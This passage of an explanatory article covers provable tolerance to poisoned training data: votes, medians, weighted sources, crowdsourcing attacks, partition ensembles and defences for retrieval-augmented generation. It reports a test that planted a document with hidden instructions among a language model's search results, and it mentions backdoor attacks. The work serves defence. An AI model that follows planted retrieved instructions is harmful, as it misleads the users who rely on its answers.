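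If the model uses raw frequencies, the local measure can be used to find a number of false records that the prediction is guaranteed to survive. When m false records are added, they make up at most a share m/(s + m) of the data behind each table, where s is the size of the smallest class. The prediction cannot change if that share is below the local limit. This condition is cautious. In the example, it fails for even one false record, although the prediction does survive one. With a hundred times as many borrowers in the same proportions, the condition guarantees that the prediction survives 84 false records, while 119 of the damaging kind would change it.

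### Does a robust prediction tend to be right?

The Ghent group has mostly tested whether robust predictions are more often correct, and whether robustness is a better way to find errors than measures of uncertainty, rather than testing tolerance itself.

Detavernier and De Bock began with artificial data to control the shift between the training and test data. They trained naive Bayes on 25, 50 or 100 records, with 100 training sets for each combination of size and shift, and ranked 1,000 test cases by each measure. They then plotted accuracy on the cases each measure ranked as most reliable. The five uncertainty measures, which included the top probability and several forms of entropy, performed worse as the training sets shrank and the shift grew. Both robustness measures declined less and varied less from one training set to another. With more data and no shift, the uncertainty and robustness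 measures performed about equally well.

The global formula did less well on real data. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) used 14 public datasets to test naive Bayes and generative forests, a version of random forests that models features and answers jointly. They compared average accuracy as they rejected more and more of the least reliable cases.

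| Setting | Datasets on which the local measure came first |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, ordinary training data | 6 of 14 |
| Generative forests, ordinary training data | 7 of 14 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 training records, a fifth of feature values corrupted | 9 of 14 |

The global measure d/(1 + d) reproduces the vote rule exactly but is poor at finding errors. It came first only once in the three settings, and Detavernier and De Bock call it uncompetitive when the training data are ordinary. On a set of heart scans with 22 features, its average accuracy with naive Bayes was 0.57, against 0.95 for the top probability. This is probably because the joint gap shrinks whenever the combination of features is rare, as almost every combination of 22 features is. A prediction about an unusual patient can rest on little data and still be correct.

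The setting with corrupted feature values comes closest to false observations. Detavernier and De Bock gave each training value a one-in-five chance of being replaced with a wrong one. The local measure did relatively better there than with ordinary data, but the values were corrupted at random rather than chosen to do the most damage.

Detavernier and De Bock averaged each case's rank by uncertainty with its rank by robustness, and the combined ranking did best in most of their comparisons. Even the weak global measure improved some rankings, perhaps because it contains information about rarity that a conditional probability leaves out.

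The newest results suggest that the exact kind of contamination matters little. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, compared mixing, total variation and a third distance, chi-squared, on 11 datasets. They found only small differences and declined to name a best measure. The difference between robustness and plain confidence was much larger for generative forests. When they kept only the tenth of cases with the highest top probability, average accuracy was 81.4 per cent, lower than when they kept nine tenths. Keeping the most robust tenth gave 90.2 to 90.5 per cent. One uncertainty measure reached 91.7 per cent, but it requires training a set of models on resampled data, while the robustness measures need only the original model.

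The joint gap also has a technical limitation. If any feature is continuous, such as an exact income, the probability of observing precisely that value is normally zero, and the global limit is zero too. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, replace it with a measure based on odds, which works out as

(P₁ − P₂)/P₁,

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the top two answers given the features. Any classifier that reports probabilities can supply these. But the link with the number of observations is gone, because votes of 6 to 4 and 600 to 400 both score one third. Lassance and De Bock also warn that the measure may favour overconfident models, and they advise users to correct the probabilities first.

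### When one observation can pull without limit

Dividing a margin by a pull works only if the pull has an upper bound. The similarity classifier above was safe because K never exceeded one. If K were an ordinary product of unscaled features, a single false borrower with a large enough income could outweigh all the true ones. Scaling the features so that K stays within fixed limits prevents this for that classifier.

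Regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, is harder to protect because the outcomes can be extreme. Almost any added record will shift a numerical prediction slightly, so it is sensible to count the prediction as changed only when it leaves a stated range. Suppose a lender predicts what an applicant can pay each month by averaging the payments of 21 similar borrowers. One false value can move a mean anywhere, so the tolerance is zero however wide the range is. Least-squares regression has the same weakness, because its predictions are weighted sums of the recorded outcomes.

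Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd proposed the median as the remedy. The median is below a threshold whenever more than half of the values are, so each value in effect counts as one vote, "below" or "above". A false payment of a billion dollars counts no more than one just above the threshold, and the rule a − b − 1 applies again.

Suppose that 7 of the 21 borrowers pay less than $400 a month, 9 pay between $400 and $600, and 5 pay more than $600. The median is then between $400 and $600. Since 16 payments are below $600 and 5 are above, the median stays below $600 if up to 10 false payments are added. Since 14 are above $400 and 7 are below, it stays above $400 if up to 6 are added. The prediction therefore stays within the range after any 6 false payments are added, whatever their size.

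The rule gives only a certificate here, because a tie in such a vote does not always move the median past the threshold. In the earlier income example, the applicant who earned 42 had nine incomes below his and one above. The rule certifies seven additions for him, one fewer than his label can tolerate.

The median protects against false observations, but with a large, clean sample from a bell-shaped distribution, it needs about 57 per cent more observations than the mean to give an equally precise estimate.

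## How does the reliability of sources, questions and features change the count?

In the votes described so far, observations counted equally or by their similarity to the new case. A lender who knows that some sources are right more often than others can also give more weight to reports from the more reliable ones. The number of false reports the prediction can tolerate then depends on which sources they come from.

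Suppose the lender asks several credit agencies whether an applicant has defaulted on an earlier loan. An agency of reliability p gives the true answer with probability p and the wrong one with probability 1 − p. Its "yes" is therefore p/(1 − p) times as likely if the applicant did default as if he didn't. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of an earlier default by that factor, and each "no" divides them by it. If the agencies make their errors independently, the factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Each agency gets the weight

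w = ln(p/(1 − p)),

and the margin, in log-odds, is the total weight behind the winning answer minus the total behind the other. If one answer was more likely to begin with, the lender adds the starting log-odds too.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace this rule to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule is right more often if the sources are independent and their reliabilities are known. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) sketches a proof that pairs each pattern of right and wrong answers among the sources with its opposite, in which every right source is wrong and every wrong source is right. A weighted vote can succeed in only one of the two patterns, so it should succeed in the more probable one, where the sources that are right have the larger sum of log-odds.

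Suppose five agencies of reliability 0.8 all answer "yes". Each has a weight of ln 4, or 1.39, so the margin is 6.93, or odds of 1,024 to 1. If false reports of "no" come from sources the lender believes are 0.6 reliable, each reduces the margin by 0.41, and the answer withstands 17 of them. If the lender believes the sources are 0.95 reliable, each false report reduces it by 2.94, and the answer withstands only two. The reports are false in both cases, so the count depends on how reliable the lender thinks the sources are. When false reports come from both kinds of source, their weights add up. Two from 0.95 sources leave a margin of 1.04, enough to withstand two more from 0.6 sources.

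### Limiting the weight of a trusted source

The weight grows without limit as p approaches one. A source that the lender believes is right 9,999 times in 10,000 has a weight of 9.21, so one false report from it outweighs all five agencies combined.

The lender can prevent this by allowing for corruption. Suppose there is a probability c that someone or something replaces a source's answer with a coin toss. The source's effective reliability is then

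(1 − c)p + c/2.

With c = 0.1, a source with a reliability of 0.99 has an effective reliability of 0.941, and its weight falls from 4.60 to 2.77. Even a perfect source has an effective reliability of only 0.95, so no weight can exceed 2.94. The same value of c reduces the five agencies' margin from 6.93 to 6.04.

| Believed reliability of the false sources | Weight | False reports withstood | Weight with a 10% chance of corruption | False reports withstood |
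|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 17 | 0.36 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 4 | 1.21 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 | 2.77 | 2 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0 | 2.94 | 2 |

The allowance reduces the number of false reports tolerated in the top row by one, but guarantees that the answer withstands any two, however much the lender trusts their sources. If a more pessimistic lender assumes that a corrupted answer is always wrong, the largest possible weight is 2.20 and the margin is 4.72, which is again enough to withstand any two false reports.

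### When one party controls many sources

Adding the weights is only correct if the sources err independently. Ten agreeing sources of reliability 0.8 have a combined weight of 13.86, or odds of about a million to one. But if one person runs all ten and gives the same answer through each, their combined weight should be no more than that of a single source, 1.39. Limiting the weight of each source doesn't solve this, because the person can open more accounts. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Waze, a navigation app that learns about traffic from its users. A driver who wants a road to himself could create many accounts and report heavy traffic on it.

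The limit therefore has to apply to the whole group. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one person controls all k sources and has chosen their shared answer by a coin toss. Otherwise the sources are independent. The probability that they all answer "yes" is 0.9pᵏ + 0.05 if "yes" is true, and 0.9(1 − p)ᵏ + 0.05 if it is false. Their combined weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second.

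| Agreeing sources of reliability 0.8 | Combined weight if surely independent | Combined weight with a 10% chance of common control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 4.16 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 13.86 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 27.73 | 0.19 |

The evidence is strongest when three sources agree. Further agreement weakens it, because 20 independent sources that are each wrong a fifth of the time would all be right only about once in 87 attempts, so common control is a likelier explanation. For the five agencies, allowing for common control reduces the margin from 6.93 to 1.93, so one false report from an outside source believed to be 95% reliable would be enough to reverse the answer.

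In practice, it is hard to know which sources belong together. Tahmasebian and colleagues note that methods for detecting multiple accounts usually rely on extra information, such as internet addresses or connections between users.

### Estimating reliability when the truth is unknown

The lender often doesn't know the reliabilities either. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate them from the answers alone, and it remains a standard method for combining labels from paid annotators. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the yes-or-no version, in which each annotator has two reliabilities: α, the probability of answering "yes" when "yes" is true, and β, the probability of answering "no" when "no" is true.

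The estimation alternates between two steps. The first uses the current reliabilities to calculate the probability that each question's true answer is "yes". The second uses these probabilities to recalculate the reliabilities. An annotator's new α is the share of questions he answered "yes", with each question weighted by the probability that its true answer is "yes". The steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

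If an annotator has one reliability, α, when the true answer is "yes" and another, β, when it is "no", the annotator's "yes" and "no" can have different weights, ln(α/(1 − β)) and ln(β/(1 − α)). For example, an annotator with α = 0.9 and β = 0.6 misses 10% of the true "yes" cases and wrongly answers "yes" in 40% of the true "no" cases. This annotator's "yes" has a weight of 0.81, while a "no" has a weight of 1.79.

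The method relies on agreement between annotators, so it can't determine on its own whether the majority is honest. Any set of answers fits equally well if every true answer is reversed and each annotator's α and β become 1 − β and 1 − α. To choose between these two explanations, the analyst has to assume that annotators are mostly right. If coordinated liars outnumber honest annotators, this assumption leads the analyst to the wrong one.

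Dawid and Skene's model also treats all questions with the same true answer as equally hard. In 2009, Jacob Whitehill and colleagues added a difficulty for each question. In their model, the log-odds of a correct answer are the annotator's ability multiplied by the easiness of the question, and this product is also the weight of the answer.

A question's difficulty doesn't affect the count if the only evidence is a set of reports on that question, because it shrinks the weights of true and false reports by the same factor. It matters when there is other evidence, such as a base rate. Suppose one applicant in ten has an earlier default, so the starting log-odds are −2.20, and the same five agencies answer "yes".

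| Easiness of the question | Reliability of each agency | Margin for "yes" | False reports from similar agencies withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.73 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | −0.46 | the answer is already "no" |

Modelling question difficulty may also protect contributors who give false answers. If they lie about only a few questions, the model can attribute the disagreement to hard questions and leave their estimated abilities high.

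### False contributors who corrupt the estimates

Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability defends well against crude lying. Miao and colleagues explain that if malicious annotators always contradict the normal ones, Dawid and Skene's method gives them low reliabilities and their answers hardly count. A plain majority vote lacks this protection. But they study a subtler attack, in which the malicious annotators agree with the normal ones on questions they have little chance of overturning. This raises their estimated reliability, which gives their false answers more weight on questions where the vote is close. The attacker knows the aggregation method and can see every normal annotator's labels, so this is near the worst case.

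The weights can be even easier to corrupt when the answers are numbers. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked a method that alternates between computing weighted averages of the workers' answers and updating the workers' weights. To get a worker's weight, the method divides all workers' total distance from the averages by that worker's own distance, then takes the logarithm. A worker responsible for a fifth of the total distance gets a weight of 1.61, one responsible for a hundredth gets 4.61, and there is no upper limit. False workers who move the averages towards their own values also reduce their own distances, which increases their weights and moves the averages further.

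In one of Fang and colleagues' datasets, 38 workers rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100, with ten workers per document. Adding four malicious workers, about 10 per cent of the total, raised the average error to 93.69. Fang and colleagues define the attack using squared distances, so this figure may mean a typical shift of about ten points, not 94. Ten points would still be a large shift for four workers to cause.

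They propose two defences. One uses an influence function to find workers with a suspicious effect on the estimates and removes them before aggregation. The other divides the workers on each document into groups, calculates a weighted average within each group, and takes the median of the averages. With the second defence, if ten workers form five groups, two false workers can spoil at most two groups. The median stays within the range of the honest workers' ratings, even if the weights are badly wrong, because any weighted average of honest ratings lies within that range.

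Tahmasebian and colleagues compared eight ways of combining yes-or-no answers, including majority voting, with malicious workers making up 10 to 60 per cent of the total. According to the summary in *RobustFed* (2021), neural networks and methods that explicitly model the workers with probabilities, such as Dawid and Skene's, were generally more robust than the rest. At 60 per cent, however, the assumption that most workers are honest no longer holds.

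Defenders can also look for agreement that the truth doesn't explain. In Dawid and Skene's model, honest annotators' answers are correlated only because they all depend on the true answer. The covariance of two annotators' answers is therefore

π(1 − π)(α₁ + β₁ − 1)(α₂ + β₂ − 1),

where π is the share of questions whose true answer is "yes". Annotators who coordinate their lies will usually break this pattern. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* presents a method that uses such pairwise statistics to identify large numbers of adversaries, including ones that cooperate.

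### When single features are wrong

So far each source has given a single answer that is either right or wrong, but a borrower's record contains many values, and one can be wrong while the others are right. Suppose each of 20 features is wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the rest. The share of records with no errors is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. In a file of 1,000 records, about 1,000 of the 20,000 values are false. Spread at random, these errors affect about 642 records, but they would affect only 50 if every value in an affected record were false.

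Errors in the features can reduce a prediction's tolerance without adding any false votes. Suppose the lender finds earlier borrowers who match an applicant on all 20 features, and that with perfect data 600 of them repaid and 400 defaulted. The prediction would tolerate 199 additional false defaults. If errors leave only 36 per cent of these records still matching, the expected vote is about 215 to 143, and the tolerance falls to about 71.

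Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues (2009), in *Propagation of Outliers in Multivariate Data*, showed how badly such errors affect standard robust statistics. Most robust estimates of a dataset's centre assume that a majority of records are clean, and give less weight to records that appear to be outliers. If 5 per cent of each feature's values contain errors, clean records are no longer a majority once there are 14 features, and if 1 per cent do, this happens at 69 features.

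Many of these estimates are also affine equivariant, which means they change correspondingly when an analyst replaces the features with weighted sums of them. This is convenient, but a weighted sum is false if any feature in it is false. Alqallaf and colleagues proved that when errors are independent, a broad class of such estimates with d features has a breakdown point of at most 1 − (½)^(1/d).

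| Features | Largest share of false values per feature before breakdown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 20 | 3% |
| 100 | 1% |

The figure for two features is the same as for the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which also depends on clean pairs.

In one simulation, Alqallaf and colleagues generated 100 records with 15 features and shifted 15 per cent of the values in each feature, so more than 90 per cent of records were likely to contain an error. As the size of the shift increased, three well-known robust estimates showed clear signs of breaking down, but the medians calculated separately for each feature hardly changed.

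Separate medians can't detect a record whose values are suspicious only in combination. For example, an age of 20 and a career of 30 years are each ordinary, but not in the same borrower. Alqallaf and colleagues suggest applying the robust methods to small sets of features and combining the results. Larger sets protect better against odd combinations but worse against scattered errors.

### Splitting the features among models

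Dividing the features into small sets can also produce a certificate. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, give each set to a separate model, which uses every record but only its own features. The models then vote. A false feature can affect only the model that uses it, so it reduces the lead by at most two votes. If 14 of 21 models predict "repaid" and seven predict "default", the prediction withstands any three false features, because the vote is still 11 to 10 at worst.

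This certificate covers a kind of corruption that counts of records handle badly. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a network in which each feature comes from a different sensor. Someone who controls one sensor can falsify that feature in every training record and in the new case. A certificate that tolerates ten false records is useless here because every record is partly false, but all of this counts as a single change when features are counted instead.

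They tested the method on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), and on two tables, one for predicting temperatures (Weather) and one for predicting house prices (Ames). A temperature prediction counted as correct if it came within 3°C of the true value, and a price prediction if it came within 15 per cent. They compared their certificates with those from randomized ablation, an older method that hides random features. Its guarantees hold only with high probability, and they cover changes to the new case but not to the training data.

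| Dataset | Features | Median certificate, split features | Accuracy | Median certificate, randomized ablation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 13 | 62.4% | 10 | 64.7% |
| MNIST | 784 | 12 | 87.2% | 10 | 93.1% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 76.1% | 1 | 75.2% |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | 65.5% | 1 | 67.2% |

Hammoudeh and Lowd say that the larger certificates reduce accuracy only slightly. This is mostly true compared with randomized ablation, but less so compared with their own method at a lower setting. On the house prices, accuracy was 84.6 per cent with a median certificate of one feature, and tolerating two more false features lowered it by 19 percentage points.

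Accuracy falls mostly because no model sees all the features. If income goes to one model and loan size to another, neither can learn that a large loan is risky mainly for people with low incomes. The models share the same training labels, so one false label can affect all of them. The main certificate therefore assumes that the labels are unchanged, although Hammoudeh and Lowd also give some theoretical results for an adversary who changes them.

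### Documents ranked by reliability

Weighted counts have recently been applied to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model searches for documents before it answers a question. The retrieved documents are the observations, and an adversary may have planted some of them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which takes a vote among the documents without considering their reliability. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the search engine's ranking, on the assumption that a false page is harder to plant at the top of the results than near the bottom.

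In the basic method, a language model first answers the question from each document separately. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The method then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the language model writes the final answer from that set alone. If several sets are equally large, the method uses the one with the higher-ranked documents.

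If the second model never makes a mistake, the true documents all agree with each other and contradict every false one. As long as fewer than half the documents are false, the largest consistent set is then the set of true documents. With ten documents, the method tolerates four replacements. The ranking matters only in a tie. If five of the ten documents are false and agree with each other, the method keeps the group that contains the top-ranked document.

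Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for a second model that makes mistakes. If at most a fifth of the documents are false, the probability that the chosen set includes a false one shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. But the conditions are strict. With 16 true documents, the second model may wrongly report a contradiction between two of them in no more than about 3 per cent of cases, and the limit tightens as documents are added. In simulations with an error rate of 5 per cent, the method still worked well with about three false documents among ten or seven among 20.

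These counts apply only to relevant documents. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, an average of 26 per cent of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer word for word. Ten search results may therefore include only two or three useful documents, and two false documents that agree could match or outnumber them. A false document could also mislead the language model without contradicting the others. Shen and colleagues reply that an adversary who wants a specific false answer has to contradict the true documents at some point.

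For longer lists, they draw small samples of documents, favouring higher-ranked ones, and look for a consistent majority among the samples' answers. If false documents hold a share η of the total weight, a sample of two is clean, meaning it contains no false documents, with probability (1 − η)², which is 0.81 for η = 0.1. With 20 such samples, the probability that at least half are clean is at least 97.86 per cent. If the final step works perfectly whenever most samples are clean, the answer is safe with the same probability. The argument requires more than half of the pairs to be clean, so with enough samples it works for any η below 29 per cent.

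The limit on η caps the total weight of false documents, so the number it allows depends on their rank. In the experiments, each of 50 documents had 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. The top document alone had about 10 per cent of the weight, and the bottom 28 together had slightly less. The same guarantee therefore covers roughly one false document at the top or 28 at the bottom.

Shen and colleagues planted one document with hidden instructions at different ranks and measured how accurately Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, answered 100 RealtimeQA questions.

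| Method | No attack | False document at rank 1 | At rank 25 | At rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 67% | 41% | 20% | 9% |
| RobustRAG | 51% | 48% | 51% | 51% |
| Weighted sampling | 72% | 54% | 68% | 72% |

With weighted sampling, the model gave the adversary's chosen answer to about 22 per cent of questions when the false document was at rank 1, and to about 1 per cent when it was at rank 50. RobustRAG gave the adversary's answer less often at rank 1, because it gives the top document no more weight than any other. Shen and colleagues also tried weights that decline linearly, which give the top document a smaller share. Accuracy improved slightly for attacks at rank 1 and fell slightly for attacks at ranks 25 and 50.

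Other systems use reliability earlier, when they choose which documents to retrieve. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes RAGRank, which includes the source's authority in a document's retrieval score. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies relevance by an estimate of the source's reliability, and tests the effect with planted passages under limited conditions. For example, a planted passage with a relevance of 0.9 from a source with a reliability of 0.3 would score 0.27, below a true passage with a relevance of 0.6 and a source reliability of 0.8, which would score 0.48. If the planted passage isn't retrieved, it doesn't count toward the number of false passages the prediction can tolerate. But if someone plants it on a site with a reliability of 0.8, it scores 0.72 and ranks above the true passage.

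## How can the tolerance of a trained model be proved?

All of these counts depend on knowing how far one false observation can move the answer. In a plain vote, an added record moves the lead by one, and in a weighted vote, a source's weight limits its effect. A neural network has no such limit, because training adjusts its parameters in response to every record. A single false image could in principle change any of its predictions.

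Researchers have found three ways to prove a tolerance. One is to divide the data among many models and let them vote, so that each false record can affect only a few votes. Another is to add so much random noise to the training labels that a few false labels make little difference. Both methods replace the original model with a more robust one. The third keeps an ordinary training method and calculates the range of models it could produce from all the allowed datasets.

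### A vote among separately trained models

Deep Partition Aggregation, the method that Levine and Feizi proposed, has four steps.

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning a record into a number, assigns each training record to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
2. They train a separate model on each part.
3. Every model votes on the new case.
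4. The answer with the most votes wins.

The rule that assigns each record to a part must depend only on the record itself. If a lender assigned records to the parts in turn, in order of arrival, one false record at the top of the file would move every later record to a different part, and every model could change. With a hash, the other records stay in the same parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records in each part and fix the random seeds.

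An added or deleted record therefore affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The certificate, which is the number of additions or deletions the prediction is proven to tolerate, is half the lead.

Suppose 250 models classify a photograph, and 130 vote "cat", 80 vote "dog" and 40 vote "deer". Adding 24 false training images can cut the lead of "cat" from 50 votes to 2 at most, leaving 106 to 104, and a 25th can tie the vote at 105 each. The prediction therefore tolerates any 24 added images, or 25 if ties go to "cat". It tolerates only 12 overwritten images, because each counts as a deletion and an addition. Even a unanimous vote of 250 tolerates only 124 additions, so no certificate can exceed half the number of models.

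The method assumes nothing about how each model learns except that training is repeatable. This makes the method very general but the certificate loose. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of the 250 models learns from about 200. The proof assumes that one false image among them is enough to change a model's answer to "dog", but often it won't change the answer at all. The true tolerance may therefore be much higher than 24.

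The same certificate covers backdoor attacks, in which the adversary corrupts the training data and adds a pattern to the test image. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this requires the extra assumption that the pattern would not fool the models if they were trained on clean data.

### What the vote costs in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column gives the largest number of additions or deletions at which at least half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

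| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood by half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

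A single network trained on all the images can exceed 99 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 90 per cent on CIFAR-10. The vote is therefore a few percentage points less accurate on MNIST, but at least 20 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with 50 models and about 35 with 250. Using more models raises the maximum number of false images that the vote can be proved to tolerate, but each model learns from fewer images and makes more mistakes.

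The best number of models depends on how many false images the user expects. On CIFAR-10, 50 models have a better median in the table than 250, but at 20 changes, 250 models certify 34 per cent of test images and 50 models certify 19 per cent. At 50 changes, 250 models still certify about 14 per cent, while 50 models can't certify any images beyond 25 changes.

Most of the lost accuracy can be recovered if only the labels can be false. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and needs only the labels from its own part. Levine and Feizi trained a network to extract useful features from the unlabelled images, then fitted a simple classifier to each part. They also assigned images to parts without using the labels, so a relabelled image affects one model instead of two. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 1,000 such models was 89 per cent accurate, and for half the test images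 the prediction was proven to withstand 392 relabelled training images. The best comparable figure for added or deleted images was nine. A user who can vouch for the images therefore gains far more than any refinement of the vote has achieved, but the certificate guarantees nothing if the images are false too.

### Random samples instead of fixed parts

Bagging is an older method that trains each model on a random sample of the data, in which the same record can appear more than once. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) showed that bagging also provides a certificate.

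Suppose r false records join n true ones, and each model learns from s random draws. A sample contains no false records with probability

q = (n/(n + r))ˢ.

Models with clean samples vote as they did before the attack. At worst, all the others vote for the runner-up. If P₁ and P₂ were the original vote shares of the winner and runner-up, the winner now has at least qP₁ and the runner-up has at most qP₂ + 1 − q. The winner stays ahead as long as

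(1 + r/n)ˢ < 1 + P₁ − P₂.

With 50,000 records, samples of 500 and a lead of 40 percentage points, the prediction tolerates 33 added records. A similar calculation gives 22 for overwritten records.

Jia and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger certificate without assumptions about how the models learn. Chen and colleagues get a slightly larger one by removing two small rounding terms from the formula.

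The vote shares are defined over all possible samples, which are far too many to train on. Jia and colleagues estimate the shares from 1,000 models, so they can say only with 99.9 per cent confidence that all the certificates for the 10,000 test images are valid. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, object that a system in use may answer an unlimited number of questions, so the chance that at least one certificate is wrong keeps growing. Certificates from fixed parts have no such chance of error.

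Bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation are hard to compare because they count changes differently. On MNIST, bagging certified 91.1 per cent of test images against 100 changes, and Deep Partition Aggregation with 1,200 models certified 92.1 per cent. But bagging counts an overwritten image as one change, while Deep Partition Aggregation counts it as two. Against 100 overwritten images, or 200 changes by its own count, Deep Partition Aggregation certified 86.5 per cent. Bagging therefore seems to be the better defence against overwriting on MNIST, although the networks also differed. Wang and colleagues report the opposite order for added images on CIFAR-10. Bagging and similar random schemes certified less than 40 per cent of test images against ten added images and less than 25 per cent against 20, while splitting the training data into fixed parts certified about 46 and 34 per cent.

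### Getting more from the same votes

Wang and colleagues' method, Finite Aggregation, splits the data into kd small pieces and trains kd models, giving each piece to d of them. Each model still learns from 1/k of the data, and a false record still reaches 1/k of the models. The gain in provable tolerance comes from looking at how those particular models vote.

With k = 250 and d = 16, there are 4,000 models. If they vote in the same proportions as before, "cat" gets 2,080 votes, "dog" 1,280 and "deer" 640, so the lead is 800. A false image that reached 16 models all voting "cat" could switch their votes to "dog" and reduce the lead by 32, so 25 such images would be enough for a tie. But a typical group of 16 has about eight votes for "cat", five for "dog" and three for "deer". Switching a "deer" vote to "dog" reduces the lead by only one, and the votes already for "dog" leave it unchanged,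 so the false image could reduce the lead by about 19. At that rate, a tie would take about 42 images.

The adversary can target the worst pieces, so the certificate lies between these two figures. Wang and colleagues calculate the greatest damage a false record could do in each piece, then add these amounts up, from the worst piece down, until the total reaches the lead. With these settings on CIFAR-10, the refined count gave half of the test images a larger certificate, by about three changes on average, and accuracy on clean data hardly changed. However, the method requires training 16 times as many models.

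*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) improves the vote without extra training by adding a second round between the top two classes. In an ordinary vote, the 40 models that voted for "deer" don't affect the margin between "cat" and "dog". But each model gives a score to every class, so in the second round its vote goes to whichever of the two it scored higher. If 30 of the 40 models scored "cat" higher, the vote becomes 160 to 90, and the prediction "cat" would tolerate 34 false images instead of 24.

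Rezaei and colleagues have to check two other ways to defeat "cat" before accepting the figure of 34. An adversary could give both "dog" and "deer" more votes than "cat" in the first round. Each false image can switch one vote from "cat" to one of them, which reduces "cat"'s lead over that class by two and over the other by one. The leads are 50 and 90, or 140 combined, so removing both takes at least 47 images. The adversary could also help "deer" overtake "dog" in the first round and then beat "cat" in the second. If the models prefer "cat" to "deer" by 170 to 80, the second round alone takes 45 images. The direct contest with "dog" takes the fewest false images to overturn, so it determines the certificate.

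Rezaei and colleagues also tested a boosted version that trains 16 networks on each part, with different random seeds, and averages their scores. The table shows the percentage of test images that each method both classifies correctly and certifies. Finite Aggregation also uses d = 16.

| Dataset and k | Accuracy without attack (fixed parts) | Changes | Fixed parts | Finite Aggregation | Fixed parts with run-off | Boosted parts with run-off |
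|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 95.8 | 100 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| | | 300 | 77.1 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 81.8 |
| | | 500 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 37.2 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 70.2 | 10 | 46.4 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 52.7 |
| | | 20 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 21.3 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 55.8 | 20 | 34.0 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 39.5 |
| | | 50 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| GTSRB, 50 | 88.8 | 10 | 74.2 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
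| | | 20 | 49.1 | 47.5 | 51.3 | 58.0 |

The run-off helps most against large attacks. It slightly reduces accuracy on clean data, because models that classify an image poorly now also influence the result. For CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, Rezaei and colleagues needed about three hours on one graphics card to train the models for the run-off and about 47 hours for Finite Aggregation. The run-off still did at least as well at both attack sizes in the table.

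One much higher result needs confirmation. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the boosted version certified 27.5 per cent of images against 20 changes when it used 16 networks per part, and 47.6 per cent when it used 32. On GTSRB, the same doubling raised the figure by less than half a percentage point. The largest improvement that Rezaei and colleagues report, about 27 points over Finite Aggregation, comes from the CIFAR-10 result with 32 networks.

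Even the best of these figures are small shares of the training data. Five hundred changes are about 0.8 per cent of MNIST's 60,000 images, and 50 are 0.1 per cent of CIFAR-10's. In a later paper, Wang and colleagues argue that if their lethal dose conjecture is true, partition votes are within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

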